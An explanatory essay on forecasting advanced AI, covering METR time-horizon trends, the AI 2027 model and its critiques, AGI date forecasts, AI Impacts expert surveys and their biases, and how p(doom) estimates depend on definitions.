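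To choose between the periods, forecasters need to explain why growth sped up. One possible explanation is that from 2024 companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable share of computing power and companies can't keep expanding it so fast. Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025. But the next models kept to the fast trend, and by April he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The new models' results are evidence against an early slowdown, but a few more models can't show how long the fast period will last.

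### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. None of the authors had 2027 as their median date, but they presented it as a plausible year and published a quantitative model to support that.

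The model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. A forecaster guesses how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years, and a co-author chose a month and a half. The model calculates when the trend will reach that horizon, adds some months for the coder to become cheap, and shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research.

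The authors gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Before any speed-up from AI research, n doublings then take

> 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of working time takes about 10 doublings, and going to ten years takes about 16. With a constant doubling time, the two thresholds are 45 and 73 months away. On the superexponential curve they are 29 and 37 months away, so a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires changes the forecast by 8 months instead of 28.

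This is one of the main targets of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a review of the model and its code by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months even if it starts at a nanosecond. A Reddit user had earlier changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

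titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They match the past about equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a few months. With only 11 data points, the past can't settle which is right. Six stories about the same data put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorses none of them.

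Some of the criticisms concern plain errors. The code implied that AI had already sped up research far more since 2022 than the authors believed. A graph the authors shared as their prediction didn't come from the model. In the more complicated version, the authors described fitting a curve to a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points, and the group paid titotal $500. Fixing the research speed-up moved the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including another critic's, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

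But the group defends the superexponential curve and would now give it more weight. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. It also argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI will exist, but it doesn't establish when the doublings start to shorten. The shortening could start long after the horizon passes a month and a half, in which case the argument wouldn't help predict when the superhuman coder will arrive. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

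People also disagree about what to do with a weak model. titotal advises against basing life decisions on one and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid the question, because somebody who goes to law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, another LessWrong post, adds that extreme uncertainty should include a real chance of early human-level AI. That seems right, but it supports taking 2027 seriously as a possibility, which requires far less precision than the model's published curves suggest.

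### Newer versions of the forecast

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new one forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI company, will arrive. It also includes limits on computing power for experiments. With Lifland's numbers, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence, but a reader who saw only the dates might think that AI had slowed down.

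By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements contributed, but Kokotajlo also changed his judgement about what the measure means. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to date the automated coder, one using company revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is U now, uplift minus one doubles every D months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, the wait is

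> D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median guesses of U = 2, D = 5 and A = 20 give 21 months, or about May 2028. His rough lower bound for today's uplift, 1.04, comes from METR's second trial with programmers and would move the date to spring 2030. An uplift of 4, the average estimate in an Anthropic staff survey, would move it to September 2027, but as we have already seen, programmers can badly misjudge their uplift.

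Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him similar dates. The methods are less independent than they seem, because the same person guessed their inputs and all three feed into the same larger model. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices, though it tried to make them before looking at the results.

### Whether faster research sustains itself

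If AI speeds up AI research, better AI could produce still better AI at an increasing pace. This requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Research can become faster than before without meeting that condition.

The AI Futures Project's models express this with a ratio b, the time one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take

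| b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13 years |

Below 1, the process accelerates until it meets some physical limit. Above 1, it keeps slowing down.

*AI 2027* used a value of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median value is 1.2 if AI improves only its "research taste" (its skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) and computing power stays fixed. The doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

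As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further gain takes more effort. The dispute is about whether AI's research taste will improve fast enough to make up for that. Nobody has measured how fast it improves over the range that matters, so the group estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Automating more of the coding helps less and less, because a company with unlimited programmers still has to wait for computers to run its experiments.

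titotal is confident that software improvements alone can't produce a runaway process. Lifland thinks they might, and he also expects help from growing computing power and automated hardware production. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 found that progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is good evidence that AI now helps research, but it can't be used to estimate b, which requires at least two successive doublings of the pace. If the pace at Anthropic goes from twice to four times the old rate in much less time than it took to double, that would be evidence for a self-sustaining process. Even then, part of the cause could be additional computing power, which the December estimate of b holds fixed.

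### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task people can, differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 from AI experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people who have forecast accurately in tournaments. The AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, which in December 2025 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The project's own dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 are for the automated coder, which needs to do only one kind of work.

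| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | most panellists agree that AGI exists | it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | the same | 2047 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | AGI, as the separate questions define it | not stated | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | automated coder | progress as fast as technically feasible | mid-2028 |
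| AI Futures Project, Lifland | automated coder | the same | mid-2030 |

The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

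The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. This calculation is approximate because the medians of two questions may come from different people.

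In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume no government or company deliberately slows AI down. Someone who expects regulation to slow AI could therefore accept all of the group's reasoning and still expect later dates.

The AI Futures Project defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gave a 60% chance in December that superintelligence would follow within three years of the automated coder, so his AGI date is probably in the early 2030s. That is much earlier than the Institute's date, even though his standard of skill is higher. The Institute's cost limit and its requirement that most panellists agree could explain some of the gap. Differences in definition can change a forecast by decades. For example, a 2023 survey of AI academics got 2047 for one definition and 2116 for another.

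A forecast about METR's benchmark avoids the problem of defining AGI. The Institute asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best horizon was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, a model would reach eight hours by February 2027, and even at METR's slowest, 196 days, it would do so in August 2027. These dates all use the same definition, so the gap of years between them comes from different expectations about the pace of progress.

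The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which requires a doubling about every seven months from April. Taking from then until the middle of 2030 to reach eight hours would mean doubling about every three years. The trend gives no reason to expect this slowdown, but the experts may have other good reasons, such as a shortage of chips or data.

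### What can be checked sooner

A forecast for 2050 is more useful if it comes with predictions for the next year or two, which can be checked sooner. The Institute also asked experts to predict the 80% horizon on METR's benchmark at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the experts had expected little more than that by December. One result doesn't refute their date for AGI, but it is a reason to doubt the slowdown they expected on this benchmark.

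In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it at most doubled. His uplift figures also imply a path that someone could check, from 2 in August 2026 to 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. METR has already found that many programmers no longer want to work without AI, so a good experiment to measure this may be hard to run. His 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 is less helpful, because he gave no rule for deciding whether they had.

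The AI Futures Project also grades *AI 2027* against events and estimates that reality has moved at about 70–90% of the story's pace.

The best 50% horizon in February 2027 would be 206 hours on the fast trend and 44 on the slow one. METR can't currently test which is closer, because its measurements become unreliable at 16 hours. The 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer. From Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would take about seven months to reach 16 hours on the fast trend and about 15 months on the slow one. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost ever more to build and time. Forecasters would then lose their best trend when they needed to know whether it was changing.

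## Surveys of AI experts

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their own dates for future AI systems, whereas a survey collects the guesses of hundreds or thousands of people. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016.

AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey, with answers from 1,580 researchers, in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean was 18.3%. The survey has three versions of this question, and 1,489 people answered one of them. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. As a group, the researchers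 gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

Individual answers differ widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%. But 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so he goes too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents split almost evenly on what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

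AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, 21 months before publishing them, so they don't show how the AI models released in 2025 and 2026 have changed researchers' minds.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Median for extinction or a similar catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
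| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column uses the general question about extinction or disempowerment, except in 2016, when AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes.

The median for catastrophe doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean, which comes from 1,321 answers. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump between them when only a few people change their answers. The median reaches 10% once more than half of respondents give 10% or more. In 2023, between a third and a half already had, depending on the question, as AI Impacts reported at the time.

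The 2023 mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites every author it can find who published in the previous year at one of five respected conferences or in one respected journal. Until 2022 it used only two conferences. It offers respondents $50 for about 15 minutes and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends her methods, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers that year, and 15% answered at least one question. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed 472 people whom it had invited by mistake.

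AI Impacts shows most respondents only some of its survey questions and assigns versions of a question at random, so a count of a few hundred answers doesn't mean that everyone else refused to answer. In the 2023 survey, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Random assignment also lets readers test the effect of wording. The groups differ only by chance, so if they give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is the likely cause.

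The dates need more processing than the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and combine the curves. AI Impacts averages them and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the probability of such machines by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, although two of the three think the machines will probably arrive later. The dates also assume that science continues without major disruption, a condition that news reports often omit.

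### Who answers

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't respond. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results have non-response bias. A commenter called lilly raised this objection in response to Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, arguing that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently.

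Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. It also describes critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

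Dietterich's refusal is an example of how non-response bias could arise. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others respond, AI Impacts hears from 60 worried people and 90 others. It would find that 40% of respondents are worried, when the true share is 18%. In general, if worried researchers are k times as likely to answer, an observed share s implies a true share of

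> s / (s + k(1 − s))

In the example, s is 0.4 and k is 3, which gives 0.4/2.2, or 18%. The next table applies the formula to the 2024 results.

| If worried researchers are | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 25% |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely to answer | 68% | 41% |
| equally likely | 51% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% | 19% |
| twice as likely | 34% | 15% |
| three times as likely | 26% | 10% |

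The survey's size does little to protect against bias in who answers. With 1,489 answers, the 95% margin of error from chance is about 2.5 percentage points. If worried researchers were only about 10% more likely to answer than other researchers, that would produce an error of the same size.

Nobody has measured k, but Grace gives several reasons to think it is close to 1. Most people who open the survey don't know that it will ask about extinction. They can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone left in protest at the later questions. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which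 is known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were similar, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

Grace's best evidence comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. The survey asks how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning they had discussed the topic a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as all respondents. The topic had been a particular interest for 10.3% of respondents. Even if all of them gave answers in the upper half, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which Grace says was also 5%.

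These checks make it very unlikely that safety campaigners produced the 5% median by answering the survey in large numbers. They don't exclude a milder bias among people with no special interest in the topic. And if researchers who barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, their answer may be closer to a first reaction than expert judgement. Grace points out that the respondents who have thought about the question most give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

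Some people, like Dietterich, stay away from surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, for example that it would help campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks such people could be something like 10% of non-respondents, though she considers that unlikely. They would then be 9% of everyone invited, nearly as many as answered. If none of them would give 10% or more, and the remaining 91% think like the respondents, the share giving 10% or more would fall only from 51% to 46%.

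AI Impacts has measured how response rates differ between some groups. In 2023 women responded at 66% of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They make up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their low response rate has little effect on the results. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected capable machines sooner and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so the results would have been somewhat more alarming if they had responded as often as others.

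Differences like these suggest that a k of 1.5 would be a generous allowance for worry, particularly as the invitation doesn't mention it. The share who gave at least 10% would then be about 41% instead of 51%. Even with a k of 3, it would be about a quarter. The survey is therefore strong evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace gives this as one of her two reasons for asking, and she doesn't regard the answers as reliable forecasts.

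Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, it would still miss the people who weren't invited. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds names. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could lead to explosive growth. Including more company researchers in the AI Impacts sample would therefore probably make its forecast dates earlier. Those researchers may know more about the newest models, but their employers profit from high expectations.

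### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better than people, and 2116 as the date when all occupations could be automated. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can also do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because "automatable" means that machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

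The same gap appeared in the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a forecast of 45 years until AI can do every task and 122 years until labour is fully automated. By 2024 the gap had shrunk from 77 years to 56, but AI Impacts still didn't know why it was so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a specific job, such as nurse or judge, while "every task" doesn't bring anything specific to mind.

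People can quote whichever of the two dates fits their own view of how soon AI will arrive. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions from 2023 and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined result better represents what the respondents believed as a group, though it is less useful for a headline.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by another team, got a similar date using a similar definition. It surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and found a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that can do every or almost every task humans can. The two teams' results differ more on very bad outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median probability of 5% from its own survey and 2% from the other team's, which asked a similar question.

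AI Impacts' own questions about extinction also produced inconsistent answers. One version asks about any future AI advances, another only about human inability to control AI systems. Loss of control is one of several ways in which AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A third version asks about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%, even though the general version has no time limit.

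The format of the answer may matter far more. In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues told a group of people the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% might only mean "very unlikely".

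Grace doubts this. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they also meant something tiny. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the experiment, and it isn't clear that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. If thinking about other rare events lowered people's estimates, she would also expect researchers who had thought a lot about the topic to give lower numbers, and they don't.

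Her first argument is the weakest, because 5% is a common way to express "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The others are better. Even if every 2024 respondent who gave less than 10% really meant zero, the mean would still be at least 9%, because a quarter of respondents gave between 10% and 25% and another quarter gave more. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples, and the lightning example may have suggested to people how low a number to give for a small risk. The experiment is better evidence that many people have no stable number in mind than that they really believe the risk is one in 20 million.

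### When nobody mentions extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns without giving them a list. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Critics of the AI Impacts survey could cite this as evidence that its questions prompt respondents to think of existential risk.

The two results are compatible because respondents estimated how probable an event is in one case and named the concern that came to mind first in the other. A researcher may put a 5% chance on extinction and still name deepfakes as her main concern because she sees them every week.

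AI Impacts gave respondents a list and found much the same order of concerns. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Both surveys are therefore evidence against the claim that extinction is AI researchers' greatest fear. But O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask for a probability, so the 3% doesn't mean that only 3% think extinction is possible.

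The London survey was about 50% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 round, but only 4% of the people it contacted responded. Grace also criticises it for excluding about a fifth of the completed surveys and for not explaining clearly how it chose whom to invite. She is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the low response rate does leave more room for non-response bias. The direction of any such bias is unknown.

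### Groups that select themselves

The median probability of catastrophe is much higher in groups that people join because they care about the subject.

| Group | What they gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | the same | 10% | 18.3% |
| attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
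| audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | as in 2023, with the word "unimpeded" added | about 50% | 50.5% |

The summit figures come from 59 leaders and thinkers who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity, and who agreed to share their answers. They have probably thought about the question more than most researchers. But many of them chose this work because they already considered the danger large, so we can't tell whether their median is so high because of what they know or because of who enters the field. A journalist who wrote that "experts" see a 25% chance of catastrophe would be reporting the views of the people most likely to believe that. A poll of AI company executives about AI's benefits would have the same selection problem.

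The Harvard audience gave its answers before the event began, so the speakers didn't cause the high median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 2023 researchers' answers partly to self-selection. It also mentions the added word "unimpeded", the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The median of 50% is approximate because it is the midpoint of the range 40% to 60%.

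Interviews with insiders are even more selective. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. The interviews help explain why these people worry, but they can't show how common the worry is inside the companies.

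Small polls can be hard to interpret even when they don't select for worried respondents. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them thought that AGI already existed, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With 103 answers, sampling error alone could shift the first figure by about eight points either way and the second by about nine.

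*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping such development. This sounds stronger than "almost 40%", but the two figures would agree if about another tenth of the Cybernews respondents wanted to stop it altogether. Both figures are higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers may well have become more cautious after the incidents of 2026, but the comparison is weak evidence of this because AI Impacts surveyed a different group and asked which pace would make them most optimistic.

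The definition of "catastrophe" matters as much as the choice of people. In June 2026, researchers at MIT published a study in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so this 10% is not directly comparable to AI Impacts' 10%, which refers to the end of human control over the future.

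### How results change in the retelling

In 2023, campaigners often said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct. The claim comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. The median estimate was 5% both for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes and for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10% for the version of that question about human inability to control AI, which only a randomly chosen part of the respondents saw.

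The campaign line used the highest of the three medians and dropped "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The omission matters because, according to Grace, some respondents commented on catastrophes other than extinction, and literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The line also should have said "half of the researchers who answered", not "half of AI researchers". A corrected version would be: "In a 2022 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that humanity's inability to control AI would lead to its extinction or permanent disempowerment."

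The claim has since become more accurate, though the other corrections still apply. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across all three versions, so campaigners no longer need to choose the most alarming version to support it.

Other retellings contain simpler errors. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* describes the 5% from 2023 as the mean prediction, but it was the median. The mean was 16.2%, so the error made the researchers sound less worried. AI Impacts made a mistake in its own favour when it announced the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time". The list of earlier rounds just below that claim gives 2,778 respondents for 2023, against 1,580 for 2024.

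The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake with its expert panel, LEAP, which it introduced in November 2025 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Institute gave the panel scenarios of how far AI might have come by 2030, one of which described rapid progress. It asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality, not how likely that scenario was. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

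Asking about the panel's future opinion has an advantage, because no scenario will match reality exactly and somebody has to decide which is closest. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Take three imaginary forecasters who all answer 23%:

| The forecaster's chance of a rapid-progress world | Votes for "rapid" in that world | Votes for "rapid" otherwise | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
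| 0% | does not apply | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |

The first forecaster is sure that progress won't be rapid but expects nearly a quarter of the panel to disagree. The third thinks rapid progress is almost as likely as not but expects the panel to be divided even if it happens. Their answers to the Institute's question are identical, so nobody can work out the probability of rapid progress from the 23%.

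After critics, including titotal, pointed out the error, the Institute corrected its report and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The earlier wording survives elsewhere. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, writes in a blog post that the average expert sees "only a 23% chance", and nothing in the post shows that the experts never gave such a probability.

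## Probabilities of human extinction

P(doom) covers both human extinction and comparable catastrophes. Two people who put it at 10% and 30% may expect the same future, because they may have different outcomes, dates or assumptions in mind.

### What the number leaves open

The choice of outcome alone can make a probability several times higher or lower. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project in which worried and sceptical forecasters argued about AI for two months. The project counted as an existential catastrophe either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. By the end, the median probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. For AI killing more than 60%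 of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' median was about eight times as high for this second outcome, which could leave billions of survivors.

AI could also take control without killing most people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project estimated that the project's definition covers only about a quarter of the catastrophic AI takeovers they expect. In the others, the economy grows and people survive but no longer decide anything important. Someone who shares that view and puts the probability of a catastrophic takeover at 40% would have to answer about 10% under the project's definition.

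A missing date matters just as much. The two groups' median probabilities for the next thousand years were close, at 40% and 30%, but these covered a wider set of bad outcomes that included very low human well-being. A sceptic from this project who is asked for a p(doom) without a date or definition could honestly say either 30% or 0.12%.

Some people give the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is built, and others include the chance that nobody builds it. If only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, then

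> P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI is built) × P(catastrophe if it is built)

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI this century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes has a p(doom) of 10%, or 20% if the question assumes that powerful AI arrives. The wording of the question made little difference in the 2023 project, because both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%.

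It is harder to tell what a forecaster has assumed about people's reactions. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrates this with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of a collision course. The lower number depends on preparation, so it doesn't show that preparation is unnecessary. We can at least calculate what the risk from an asteroid would be if nobody acted, but we can't do that for AI, because people build the technology, and companies make it controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

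Warnings about extinction can lower estimates of its probability by prompting people to act on the risk. Six of the 11 worried participants reduced their estimates during the 2023 project, and three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown was more likely. A fall in p(doom) may mean that the technology looks safer, or only that more people are trying to make it safe.

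### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of human extinction, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify has to give the people who lose out a better reason than someone's probability estimate. They then consider the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate and reject each one.

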